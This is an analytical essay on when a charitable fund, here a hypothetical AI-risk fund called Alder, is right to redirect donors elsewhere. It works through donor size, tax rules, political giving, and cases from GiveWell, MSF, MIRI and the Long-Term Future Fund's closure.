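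## Fitting the advice to the donor

A donor who can wait until summer 2027 and then reconsider may need different advice from one who has to give by the end of December. Donors also differ in how much they give, how much time they have, whom they know, what they value and where their money comes from. Alder's managers can therefore be right to accept one donor's gift and advise another to give elsewhere on the same day.

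Zvi Mowshowitz has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he says he thinks groups that regrant money were clearly the wrong choice for that fund, presumably because it already had people choosing grants. But he considers the same groups reasonable for donors who don't want to do much research, especially those giving small amounts.

### How much research a gift deserves

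Michael Aird's rate of one hour for every $10,000 gives a rough idea of how much work a gift justifies. A $2,000 gift would get 12 minutes, a $200,000 gift 20 hours, and a $20 million gift 2,000 hours, which is about a year's work for one person.

Suppose that 20 hours of searching gives a donor an even chance of finding a project worth 10 units per $1,000, and that the donor will otherwise give to Alder, at 6. The expected value is

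0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

so the search adds 2 units per $1,000. For the donor with $200,000 that is 400 units, a third more than Alder alone would produce. For the donor with $2,000 it is 4 units. This donor could do as much good by giving Alder another $667, so anyone who can earn and donate more than about $33 an hour should skip the search and work instead. Mowshowitz's advice is similar. Small donors should check only as much as their time is worth, because trying to choose perfectly may stop them from giving at all.

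A donor lottery avoids this problem. If 100 people each put in $2,000 and the winner of a draw decides where all $200,000 goes, each person still directs $2,000 on average. But only the winner has to do the 20 hours of research.

### Knowledge that funders lack

Mowshowitz thinks the best gifts go where the donor has local knowledge, such as first-hand experience of how good someone's work is. If a project is easy for any funder to understand and still lacks money, other funders have probably seen it and turned it down. A donor who knows that other funders haven't heard of the project can expect a gift to do much more good.

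Suppose a donor with $2,000 knows a graduate student who needs that sum to finish a project, and the donor judges the grant to be worth 20 units per $1,000. By that estimate, the grant would produce 40 units, compared with 12 if the donor gave the money to Alder. The student might never apply to Alder, because applying for $2,000 takes about as much effort as applying for $50,000.

The donor could easily be wrong, since people tend to overrate their friends, and it's awkward to stop supporting a friend whose project is failing. Alder's managers could help by reading a page about the student and saying whether they see a problem. That would take a few minutes, and they might gain an applicant.

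Mowshowitz also objects to always asking what one more dollar would do. If donors pay only for work that would otherwise collapse, groups learn to leave their best projects unfunded, and groups that budget carefully get less money. This is a good reason for a donor to keep paying the core costs of a group that has done excellent work for years, even if somebody else would probably cover them. The objection matters less for a first gift to a fund, which hasn't yet had a chance to respond to the donor's habits.

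### The argument over small donors

In 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors in the effective altruism community had committed about $46 billion. Some people concluded that small gifts no longer mattered. Todd replied that the value of a gift depends on what the next dollar buys, however large the total, and illustrated this with made-up numbers:

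| Money spent | Good done per dollar |
|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1,000 |
| Next $10 billion | 100 |
| Next $100 billion | 10 |

Large donors with a total of $10 billion get an average of 190 units of good per dollar, but their last dollar yields 100, the same as a small donor's dollar. If another $10 billion comes in, the next small gift yields only 10 per dollar. In both cases, a small donor does as much good per dollar as the large funders do with their last dollar. Todd thought small donors could sometimes do better by supporting people that large funders don't know or by giving where the law limits the size of gifts.

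A critic who was "red teaming" the argument asked why a donor should think a project is good if Open Philanthropy hasn't funded it, and why the donor should add more if it has. Todd had assumed that when a small gift saves a large funder money, the funder spends the savings on something nearly as good. The critic thought this was true only of a funder with a fixed annual budget. A funder that pays for everything above its bar, or everything it has time to evaluate, would leave the savings unspent. Todd answered that the money gets spent eventually, so a small gift still adds to what the community can do over the years.

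Events soon tested the critic's default assumption. More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, and it disappeared in November 2022. The ten near misses that the Long-Term Future Fund listed a year later together cost $467,000, so 234 donors with $2,000 each could have paid for all of them. No large funder had done so, even though Open Philanthropy still had billions.

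By 2026, however, Coefficient Giving looked a lot like the critic's third kind of funder. Its staff say they turn down or delay good proposals because they lack time. If they are right, a small donor who tops up a group that Coefficient already supports may mostly leave Coefficient with more unspent money. But the critic's first question then has an easy answer, since a project may lack Coefficient's money simply because nobody there has read about it. Small donors still matter, as long as they or their fund can find such projects.

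### What the anchor leaves undone

Sometimes a large funder says publicly what it won't pay for. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and by default not to enter new ones. One commenter put its grants at about $600 million a year, so the gap could have been as large as $30 million, thirty times Alder's budget. Much of the gap was in animal welfare, but Good Ventures also did not plan to fund work that Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to do exploring whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

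Dustin Moskovitz explained that grants take up his attention and cause him worry, as well as using his money. He would rather someone else took over a cause he wasn't convinced by, such as insect welfare, if they felt strongly about it. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that used up Good Ventures' limited attention. It therefore expected the marginal opportunities left for other funders "to look stronger going forward".

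A donor who cares about the interests of AI systems had a good reason to leave a fund like Alder after that announcement, since nothing on Alder's list would help. But advice to leave can go out of date quickly. By October 2025, Good Ventures was open, case by case, to funding this work again and to funding a wider range of AI policy groups on the political right. Other donors had also become more important to its partner, Coefficient Giving, whose *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from them that year, more than double the year before.

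In January 2025 Todd wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. Shortly before, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had said that Good Ventures didn't want to fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but that this hardly affected total funding for that work. According to the team member, other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions, but the team had searched for years and found few proposals good enough. Oliver Habryka replied that the team didn't meet most of the people who could do the work, and that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged those people from trying.

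Both accounts could be true. If founders expect a refusal, they never write a proposal, and grantmakers see few good ones. Another $1 million for this work would probably have done little by itself, but a donor who knew three or four capable people in conservative policy circles might have done a great deal by telling them money was available.

### Gifts without a tax deduction

Some funding gaps last longer because the law creates them. Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organisations. Donors can deduct gifts to them from taxable income, but these charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations and corporate matching schemes mostly can't support 501(c)(4)s, which therefore depend heavily on individual donors.

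*Stop donating to AI safety research* urges individual donors to fill this gap. It points out that the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) group working on AI safety spent $310,000. The size of this difference doesn't show what another $100,000 of lobbying would achieve. A commenter added that some advocacy groups with ordinary charitable status are short of money too, and that donors can't easily tell who is good at lobbying because it happens so privately.

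The same piece works out what the lost deduction costs. Under the rules that began in 2026, a donor gets no deduction for gifts up to 0.5% of income, and top earners save at most 35 cents of federal tax on each dollar above that. Someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity therefore pays, after tax,

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

For the same personal cost, the donor could give a lobbying group only $658,750, so the group has to do about 1.52 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. This ratio is the same for anyone in the top bracket who gives a fifth of their income. The ratio is 1 for a donor who gets no deduction, including anyone whose gifts fall below the 0.5% floor. State taxes and gifts of shares change these figures, so a large donor needs an accountant.

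Suppose Alder's managers know a lobbying group whose next $1,000 would buy 8 units. A donor who gets no deduction should prefer it to Alder, at 6. A top earner should stay with Alder unless the group is worth more than

6 × 1.52 ≈ 9.1

units per $1,000. The managers can give these two donors opposite advice without changing their opinion of either organisation.

The best recipient also depends on the size of the gift. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, welcomed individual donors "at any amount" because they would show that it had broad support.

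### Gifts to candidates

The law also limits how much one person can give to a political campaign. For the 2026 midterms, an individual could give a candidate for Congress $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A donor with $20 million could therefore give no more to a candidate's campaign than a donor with $7,000.

Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) found that Anthropic employees had made 302 such gifts by the end of March, worth more than $880,000. Of this, $186,000 went to Alex Bores, who wrote New York's main AI safety law. Because each donor could give him at most $7,000, the money came from at least 27 people.

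Super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates, had spent about $25 million on races involving AI, or 28 times as much. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI advocacy group, told Transformer that campaigns value direct gifts more because they control how to spend the money. That is plausible, but the direct gifts would have to be far more effective per dollar to have as much influence. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, has estimated that gifts to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. *Stop donating to AI safety research* repeats the figure but says its author hasn't checked it.

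These gifts have other drawbacks. Only citizens and permanent residents can make them, the public can see who gave, and an unpopular donor can embarrass a candidate. If Alder is a 501(c)(3), the ban on taking part in campaigns "directly or indirectly" probably bars its managers from telling donors to support a candidate, however useful they think the gift would be. They should ask a lawyer before they recommend a lobbying group.

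### Money with no ties to AI companies

METR needs donors with no stake in the AI companies it assesses, and it cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from some of these employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

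If Alder's managers advise an Anthropic engineer to give to METR, METR will receive none of the money, so p is zero and the advice fails no matter what METR could do with the gift. The same advice may be excellent for a doctor or a teacher. The managers should also check with METR before granting it money from a pool that includes gifts from AI company employees.

Refusing such gifts doesn't make an evaluator completely independent. METR still uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies to run their models. Money from unaffiliated donors can make that computing easier to replace.

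### What Coefficient's staff suggest

Every December, staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, publish a list of places where individuals might give. As of 19 November 2026, the latest edition is *Suggestions for Individual Donors from Coefficient Giving Staff* (2025). The staff chose many of the seven suggestions because they suit individuals, and they warn that these aren't necessarily Coefficient's strongest grantees. Each suggestion reflects the view of one person or team.

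Some entries show what a large funder thinks others can do better. The farm animal team recommends a fund with open applications, which can reach new groups with no contacts among funders. Cures Within Reach, a charity that tests whether existing drugs can treat other diseases, will design a call for proposals around the interests of a donor who gives at least $75,000.

METR is the only suggestion that works directly on catastrophic risk, and it isn't a Coefficient grantee. The technical AI safety team recommended it partly because it refuses money from AI companies but has to compete with them for staff. The case for giving looked strong at the time, since METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said its three main lines of work could each use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six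 months.

Some of that money may be for later years, and METR has ambitious plans for it. METR's *Why donate?* also says that its independence rests on having a wide range of donors, which a few large commitments can't provide. Even so, a donor using last year's list this December should first ask METR what another gift would pay for. Alder's managers should date any recommendation they publish and review it at least twice a year.

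### When other funders had good reasons

A gap in funding may also mean that other funders looked at the work and correctly turned it down. Managers who send donors towards neglected work need to know whether earlier funders refused because of their own constraints or because of problems with the project. A foundation's legal limits, concerns about its reputation and lack of staff time don't apply to an individual donor, but a weak plan or a real chance of doing harm is a reason for any funder to refuse.

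Alder's estimate of 8 for the lobbying group should already include this doubt. Suppose the managers think there is a 75% chance that other funders stayed away for reasons of their own, in which case the group is worth 12 units per $1,000. They give a 25% chance to the possibility that the others saw a real danger, such as a clumsy campaign that turns legislators against safety laws, and value the group at −4 in that case:

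0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × (−4) = 8

For a donor who gets no deduction, the group beats Alder if the first chance is above 62.5%, but for a top earner it has to be above 82%. The managers may be able to settle the question by calling one or two of the funders who said no. If several careful funders declined despite having no legal or reputational obstacle, 75% is much too high.

### Three donors who ask Alder for advice

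Suppose three people write to Alder in the same week. The first is a teacher with $2,000, no spare time and no tax deduction. Birch's next dollar is worth 6.5 units per $1,000 after offsetting, compared with 6 for Alder's, so sending the teacher to Birch would gain only one unit, and only if the teacher didn't lose interest before donating.

The second donor is a surgeon who earns $1 million, has no ties to AI companies and wants to give $200,000. The surgeon can spend 20 hours on research and is giving enough to pay for a whole project or join a shared round like Lightcone Commons.

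The third donor has $20 million from shares in an AI company. Alder's remaining applications cost $700,000, so at least $19.3 million would sit in its account. This donor could hire a full-time grantmaker or use the advisers who work with people giving $1 million or more a year. Mowshowitz warns that everyone a rich donor meets can end up trying to raise money from them. He says Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could honestly say he didn't control the decisions.

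| Gift | Alder's advice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Stay with Alder, or enter a donor lottery. | The teacher knows a good small project that no funder has seen, or shares the aims of a lobbying group worth more than 6. |
| $200,000 | Look elsewhere for about 20 hours first, starting with groups that need independent money. Give to Alder if nothing beats 6. | A lobbying group would have to be worth more than 9.1, because the surgeon would lose the deduction. |
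| $20 million | Give Alder at most $300,000, for the second fellowship cohort. Hire a grantmaker or an adviser for the rest, and don't plan on funding METR. | Alder finds many more strong applications and the staff to evaluate them. |

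## Why funds seldom send donors away, and how to check their advice

If Alder's managers follow their own advice, they will turn away $19.7 million of the third donor's $20 million. Few real managers would find that easy, and public cases of a fund sending money to a different organisation are rare. Some of the reasons are selfish and some are good, but donors can't easily tell which apply because managers say nothing in either case.

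### What managers lose by giving the advice

If a fund spends 10% of its donations on running costs, its managers give up $100,000 of their own budget when they send a $1 million gift elsewhere, and that might be somebody's salary. They may also lose standing, since people tend to judge a fund by how much it grants. The applicants they would have funded know to blame them, and the other fund's grantees may never learn that they helped. A donor who gets to know the other fund's staff may not come back when the first fund has better grants to offer.

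Even honest managers can give biased advice if they question other people's need for money more strictly than their own. Hoffman accused GiveWell and its partners of this in *GiveWell*, the last post in a series about them. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy generally recommended giving a charity no more than it could use in the short run, yet Good Ventures was keeping billions for Open Philanthropy's future grants. That implied Open Philanthropy had room for $10 billion, a figure Hoffman doubted it could justify by the standard it applied to charities. He argued that holding money is as much a funding decision as making a grant.

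Some difference is fair, because a foundation with an endowment can plan over decades and most charities can't. But the criticism applies well to a public fund. Alder's managers could ask themselves, as they would ask any applicant, what they will do with the next $100,000, by when, and what will happen if they don't get it.

### Good reasons for silence

A donor who hears that a fund doesn't need money may lose interest in the whole cause. Suppose someone gives Alder $100,000 a year and would continue for four more years. With this year's delay, the gift is worth 420 units at Alder and 650 at Birch, so redirecting it gains 230. If each later gift would also be worth about 420 units, the four together are worth 1,680. The advice therefore does harm if it raises the chance that the donor stops giving altogether by more than

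230 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 14%

This counts only donors who leave the cause. If the donor keeps giving to Birch instead, Alder loses $400,000 in later gifts, but work on existential risk loses little or nothing. Managers can easily confuse a donor who leaves the cause with one who moves to another fund, because both have the same effect on their budget.

Other donors may also overreact. Under a GiveWell post about a charity with little room for more funding, a reader pointed out that if all the charity's donors stopped giving, it couldn't pay for its current work. GiveWell replied that the advice was for people who gave mainly because of its analysis, and that supporters with other reasons might do well to continue. Alder's managers should also say whom their advice is for. If a vague notice that they had "enough" deterred $350,000 in regular gifts, Alder would lose the first policy fellowship, worth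 3,500 units, to gain 230 units from one redirected donor. And if the managers announce that a larger funder will probably fill a gap, they may create a giver's dilemma.

### GiveWell's "full" charities

GiveWell has told donors several times that a charity it admired had enough money for now. VillageReach, which works on health supplies in poor countries, was its top-rated charity from July 2009 to November 2011, and GiveWell donors gave it over $2 million. More than $1.1 million of that came in 2010, enough to meet its needs for about a year. GiveWell kept it in first place for most of 2011 because it had found nothing comparable, but told readers to expect a new top charity by December.

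GiveWell's *Top charities for holiday season 2011* (2011) replaced VillageReach that November with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bednets, and the deworming charity SCI. The economist Alex Tabarrok, writing on the blog Marginal Revolution (2011), asked when a charity or evaluator had last said that its fundraising had succeeded and that needs were now more urgent elsewhere. He called this impressive and said he would give to AMF and several of GiveWell's other top charities.

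The change may have looked simpler than it was. GiveWell's staff said in a comment that VillageReach still had significant needs and no guarantee of meeting them. Four months later, GiveWell reported discouraging progress in several areas. Donors who had understood only that an excellent charity needed no more money now had a second reason to give elsewhere.

GiveWell moved more gradually with Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit low-income first-time mothers in the United States. In September 2010, GiveWell's *Nurse-Family Partnership and room for more funding* (2010) warned that the charity had commitments of about $50 million and could probably operate through 2015 without new gifts, so any donation in the meantime would probably sit in reserve. In its full review, GiveWell (2010) added another warning sign: from 2007 to 2009, the charity took in about twice what it spent,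 a surplus of around $25 million. Yet it remained GiveWell's top US choice, as Nurse-Family Partnership (2010) announced in a December press release. GiveWell moved it below its top charities only in 2011. A donor who read only the ranking would have missed the warning for a year.

GiveWell stopped recommending AMF in November 2013. AMF had received $10.6 million because of the recommendation but had since funded only one distribution, which cost about $1 million. GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)* explains that AMF had more money than its usual small distributions required, but not enough to supply most countries by itself. AMF also asked for unusually detailed reports, so some governments may have preferred other funders. GiveWell thought a few million dollars more would make the problem worse, because AMF would have to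 find more distributions without gaining much bargaining power. With $30 million to $40 million more, AMF might have been able to supply a whole country.

AMF disagreed. It said it could easily give out all its nets if it were willing to let thieves take many of them, but that it owed its donors more care. Giving What We Can also kept recommending AMF, and its *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) argued that the two evaluators disagreed less than it seemed.

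GiveWell had said it would reconsider once AMF committed most of the money it held. In 2014, AMF agreed to pay about $2 million for 676,000 nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo (GiveWell, *Against Malaria Foundation finalizes distribution agreement for ~676,000 nets*). AMF finalised several distributions there and in Malawi that year, and in December GiveWell (2014) listed it among the top charities again.

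AMF's suspension did no lasting damage. In August 2026, GiveWell made its largest grant ever, giving AMF $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* calls it lazy shorthand to describe a charity as "full". AMF struggled to spend $10.6 million in 2013 and can now use 26 times as much in one country, which supports that criticism.

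GiveWell lost little from any of these decisions, because donors who left VillageReach or AMF could follow its next recommendation. A fund that sends donors to a rival gives up more.

### Médecins Sans Frontières and the tsunami

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) received a large number of gifts after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. Three days later its US office posted a notice that its relief programme was almost fully funded. By 4 January MSF had about €40 million worldwide and was asking donors to stop earmarking gifts for the tsunami and to support its other emergency work instead.

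Other charities were nervous. Chip Lyons, president of the US fund for UNICEF, told the Los Angeles Times he was concerned the public would think nobody needed more money (*Charities Debate When to Say They Have Enough*). A nightclub manager organising a benefit dropped MSF and chose Oxfam, UNICEF and AmeriCares instead. But the health company Kaiser Permanente was impressed that MSF had asked first, and let it use the company's $500,000 gift anywhere.

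MSF had its own reasons to speak up. It would not spend earmarked money on anything else without the donor's consent, so a surplus was of little use to it. The American Red Cross had also angered the public after the 11 September 2001 attacks by planning to spend donations meant for victims on other causes. Alder has less reason to be candid, because it can nearly always find some grant to spend a gift on.

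Money kept arriving anyway. According to its *One year after the Indian Ocean tsunami disaster*, MSF received €110 million in all and needed about €25 million for its tsunami work in 2005. It wrote to donors asking to use the rest elsewhere, and 1% of those it contacted requested a refund. By the end of the year it expected to have spent €65.4 million on other emergencies, including the food crisis in Niger and the war in Darfur.

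MSF's French newsletter said the decision had strengthened donors' trust, though a charity isn't a neutral judge of that. France's public auditors provided better support for the decision. Jarry (2007) reports that nearly half of the €323 million in French tsunami aid was still unspent at the end of 2005, and that the auditors blamed the volume of donations. Lyons was right that survivors still needed help, but many charities couldn't quickly turn more money into help.

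### MIRI's years without a fundraiser

Among existential-risk organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once did mainly technical research and now argues for an international halt to frontier AI development, has come closest to telling donors it had enough. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) said MIRI would hold no formal fundraiser that winter, because it had received strong support, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and because its main research programme had largely failed. MIRI planned to make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. It held no formal fundraiser in 2021 either.

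In December 2024, MIRI (2024) cancelled another planned fundraiser and wrote, "We aren't in urgent need of more funds". It had $16 million, enough for just over two years, and aims to keep at least two years' spending in reserve. It still invited gifts, partly to learn whether donors liked its new strategy. A small donation is a reasonable way to show that, but an expression of interest would have worked nearly as well.

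A year later MIRI did hold a fundraiser, which brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. If so, it had about $24 million, enough for more than three years at the spending rate it had forecast for 2025. In the announcement, MIRI thanked donors and mentioned plans to hire, but didn't suggest that the next donor give elsewhere. MIRI has been unusually open about its finances, yet it didn't name a better use for the money in any of these years.

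### How much of the money arrives

A fundraiser for Ambitious Impact, which helps people start new charities, suggests another charity doing similar work when a donor offers money the organisation has no room for. The fundraiser reports being "pretty successful" at redirecting gifts this way, but gives no figures and says it isn't always possible.

The fundraiser also thinks the total amount people give is fairly fixed, because giving has stayed at about 2% of GDP. Someone replied that individual donors are easier to influence than this suggests, especially those who haven't thought much about their giving, and that many could give more if somebody cultivated them. The reply seems right about individuals, because the national total can stay flat while some people give much more and others stop. A donor might give less if Alder turns them away carelessly, or more after an hour of good advice.

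With this year's delay, Alder's advice to give to Birch pays if at least 65% of the money arrives, and without the delay the threshold is 92%. Both figures assume that leaked money does no good. If it is worth v_leak on average, the advice pays when

p > (v_own − v_leak) ÷ (v_alt − v_leak)

| | Leaked money is worth 0 | Leaked money is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder would hold the gift for a year (4.2) | 65% | 49% |
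| Alder would spend the gift now (6) | 92% | 89% |

MSF's experience gives a rough idea of p. In Canada, 90% of donors agreed to redirect their gifts to its emergency fund, according to CMAJ (2005). The worldwide figures were lower at first. MSF's *Post-tsunami* reports that after six months, donors had released 52% of the money, MSF was still seeking permission for another 23.5%, and it had refunded 1%. So donors had released about 68% of what MSF hoped to redirect, and MSF was still waiting for permission to use most of the rest.

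Either figure would justify Alder's advice if Alder faces a year's delay. Without the delay, 68% would be too low, and 90% would be enough only if leaked money were worth at least 1.5 units per $1,000. Alder should probably expect less than MSF achieved, because MSF's donors had already paid and their money stayed with a charity they knew, while a donor whom Alder sends to Birch has to study a new fund and make a new payment.

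Alder's managers could avoid most of the leakage by accepting the gift and, with the donor's written consent, granting it to Birch. Even if this cost 2% in fees and paperwork, the $100,000 would buy 637 units. If that isn't possible, they could introduce the donor to someone at Birch and check a month later whether the money had arrived.

### Advice that suits the adviser

Managers can also be too willing to send donors away. Suppose one of Alder's managers sits on the board of a third fund, Cedar, and the managers rate its next dollar at 8 units per $1,000. They would send a donor there rather than to Birch, which is rated at 6.5. If a scorer with no ties to either fund rates Cedar at 5, then by that score a $100,000 gift would do 150 units less good at Cedar than at Birch.

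Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few full-time grantmakers, and managers often know their friends' work best. Disclosing the ties helps donors decide how much to trust the managers. In *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, the chief executive of Fortify Health, which has received money from GiveWell, says much of the article's optimism is that of a potential beneficiary and tells readers to "discount accordingly". Donors face the same question of trust when a fund closes and its managers recommend a successor.

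Overworked managers may also recommend another fund because it saves them from evaluating more grants. Alder's managers have used up their 100 hours, which is a reason to send the $100,000 to Birch. But if they paid an outside evaluator $1,000, the remaining $99,000 would buy 594 units at Alder this year. Redirecting the gift beats that only if at least 91% of it reaches Birch. Managers should find out what more capacity would cost before they tell a donor they have none.

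### Five checks for a donor

A donor can test a fund's advice, or its silence, with a few emails:

1. Has the fund published in advance the conditions under which it would turn money away? The American Red Cross set a cap of $400 million for tsunami relief when it had raised about $150 million. GiveWell promises to tell donors if better options exist, but hasn't said what level of funding would trigger this. A promise without a number is better than none, but donors can't tell when the fund has broken it.
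2. How much uncommitted money does the fund hold, and how long would it last at the current rate of spending? If the answer is more than two years, the managers should be able to explain why they need another gift now.
3. What do the managers gain or lose if the donor follows their advice? The donor should ask about shared staff, board seats and funders, and whether the fund's salaries depend on the gift. A conflict of interest is a reason to get a second opinion and not proof that the advice is wrong.
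4. Does the recommended organisation agree that it can use the money, and by when? It's also worth asking another evaluator, as donors to AMF could in 2013. If the two disagree, their reasons will be more useful than their rankings.
5. What happened the last time the fund gave this advice? MSF published figures after three, six and twelve months. A fund that has redirected donors should know roughly how much money arrived and what it paid for. One that has never done so should at least be able to describe a case in which it would.

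Alder's managers could answer the first check with a short public notice. It might say that they will stop asking for money at $1,000,000 a year, or sooner if they hold enough money for more than twelve months of grants, and that they will then name an alternative and disclose any ties they have to it. It should also say when they will start asking again.

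## Closing a fund and sending its donors on

Alder's notice assumes that its managers will want to ask for money again. They may not, for instance because a larger funder now funds most of their applicants or they have found better things to do. They then have to decide whether to keep the fund open and what will happen to the people who were relying on it.

### A cap, a pause or closure

A cap is enough when a fund's first grants are good and only the later ones are weak. A pause suits a problem that should pass, such as a backlog of applications, as long as the managers set a date to decide whether to reopen. Closing makes sense if the managers wouldn't start the fund today.

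To redirect one gift, Alder's managers only have to compare the next dollar in each fund. Closing Alder would also give up its best grants. With $1,000,000, Alder produces 15,000 units. On the original figures for Birch, before any offsetting, the same money there would buy

200 × 9 + 250 × 7 + 550 × 5 = 6,300 units

with the sums in thousands of dollars. So even though Birch has the better next dollar, closing Alder and sending all its donors to Birch would lose 8,700 units.

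That loss depends mostly on what happens to Alder's applicants. If Birch takes all five applications and agrees with Alder's scores, it will fund them before anything left on its own list, and nothing is lost. If Birch takes only the top three, they yield 8,500 units for $400,000 and the other $600,000 yields 4,300, so the loss is 2,200 units. Suppose Alder's managers could do an extra 3,000 units of good a year in other jobs. They should close the fund if Birch will take those three applications, but not if it will take none.

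Grantees also need time to find other money. Civil Society's *Funder publishes plans for final £5m of grants ahead of closure* (2026) describes the Joffe Trust, a British funder of work against illicit finance, which announced in 2020 that it would close in 2031. The trust has now published plans for its last £5 million of new grants, on top of £2.7 million it had already committed. A public fund that depends on new donations can't promise eleven years' notice, but it can usually tell its grantees a few months before it announces the closure publicly.

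### What to settle before the announcement

Managers who have decided to close should be able to answer these questions before they say so publicly:

1. How much of the balance does the fund owe to grantees, including later instalments? That money isn't available for anything else.
2. What did the fund tell donors it would do with their gifts, and which uses of the remaining money fit that description?
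3. Who will allocate the remaining money, by what date, and what ties do they have to the likely recipients?
4. Will every applicant get either a decision or somewhere else to apply? The managers need an applicant's permission before they share an application.
5. What happens to recurring gifts? The safest default is to stop them and ask each donor to choose again.
6. How thoroughly has anyone checked the recommended alternative, and when?

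The second question causes the most argument. In an old discussion about EA Funds, one critic argued that someone entrusted with money for A should give it to A even if they think B is better. A fund manager replied that many donors wanted the managers to use their own judgement, with very few limits. Both agreed that grants should stay broadly within a fund's stated scope, which is a sensible minimum for leftover money too.

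Keeping to the purpose donors stated may sacrifice very little good. Suppose Alder closes with $300,000, of which $60,000 came from donors who asked for it to go to nuclear work. Sending everything to Birch would produce 2,500 units. If the managers instead give the $60,000 to a nuclear fund where additional money produces 6 units per $1,000, the total is 2,440, about 2% less.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

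In late 2024, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers argued that it should continue because almost nobody else did its job. It paid for early work by AI safety researchers outside the big labs, helped people change careers, backed odd projects that other funders avoided, and gave researchers funding independent of AI companies. The manager thought this required well over $1 million a year, since $1 million pays for only about ten person-years of work. There had been serious talk of closing the fund in January 2022 and letting others take over, but many of the proposed replacements never appeared. The manager tentatively advised carrying on until solid replacements existed.

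The Long-Term Future Fund granted only $1.2 million in 2025, barely above the level that manager had called the minimum, and announced its closure on 11 August 2026. Caleb Parikh explained in the closing post that few other funders worked on AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but several now run large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

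Parikh's other reason was legal. The grants Parikh found most exciting often created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds, because they went to individuals or companies, or to work close to policy advocacy. Over time Parikh had begun to choose grants partly by what the Centre could comfortably handle.

Now that other funders have arrived, much of the 2024 argument no longer applies, especially the part about career changes, but the point about independence still stands. Parikh sees the billions that AI company employees may give as a sign that this is an exciting time for grantmaking, whereas in the 2024 argument AI companies' influence was a reason to keep a separate fund.

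People with small projects outside AI have also lost an obvious place to apply. The Transformative AI Fund would probably reject a proposal like the 2023 study of Australia after a nuclear war, because the fund supports nuclear and biosecurity work only where it overlaps with AI. Lightcone Commons might consider such a study, since its evaluators can recommend anything.

The managers' wish to do other work is the most convincing reason. A fund like this depends on its managers' judgement, so it has little to offer donors once those managers would rather do something else. The legal reason is harder to assess. Parikh calls it a matter of preference, not a problem the successor inherits, but the successor has the same legal home and may make the same kinds of grant. EA Funds is working on smoother procedures. A donor who likes unusual grants should ask how many the new fund has managed to pay.

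### The $3.7 million left over

The managers said their duty to donors was to get the most expected impact from the money within the fund's scope. They kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applications and other projects meant to improve the long-term future, and planned to spend most of it through the first Lightcone Commons round. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Parikh thought this split would respect donors' preferences and help two new institutions get started, without forcing the managers to lower their standards much to spend the money.

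The claim about the bar is worth checking, because $2.8 million is more than twice what the fund granted in all of 2025. If a fund spent that much in one round on its own applications, it would probably have to fund some it ranked much lower. A shared round makes the claim more believable, since the managers can choose from everyone's applications. Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants by 14 November.

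Habryka helped manage the old fund and runs the platform, so Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, which would have been $140,000 on $2.8 million of grants. A commenter under the closing post welcomed the waiver but said that bias in who gets the money is the more important conflict of interest. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognises it.

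The same objection applies to the choice of destinations. Habryka founded one, and Parikh advises the other. Donors had trusted these managers' judgement, so these ties don't make either choice wrong. But the managers could answer most of the objection by listing any personal ties when they publish the final grants, and by asking someone with no role at either destination to review the split.

### A new fund under a new name

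The Long-Term Future Fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so Parikh didn't want the new team to use the fund's name. Under that name, the team would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it hadn't earned.

The change had the intended effect on Giving What We Can, whose *Effective Altruism Funds* says that its favourable 2023 evaluation of the old fund doesn't carry over, so the new one starts without a recommendation. It does call the seed grant a "positive signal", because the old managers could have granted that money themselves. The signal seems fairly weak, because the old managers kept control of three quarters of the money and Parikh advises the new fund.

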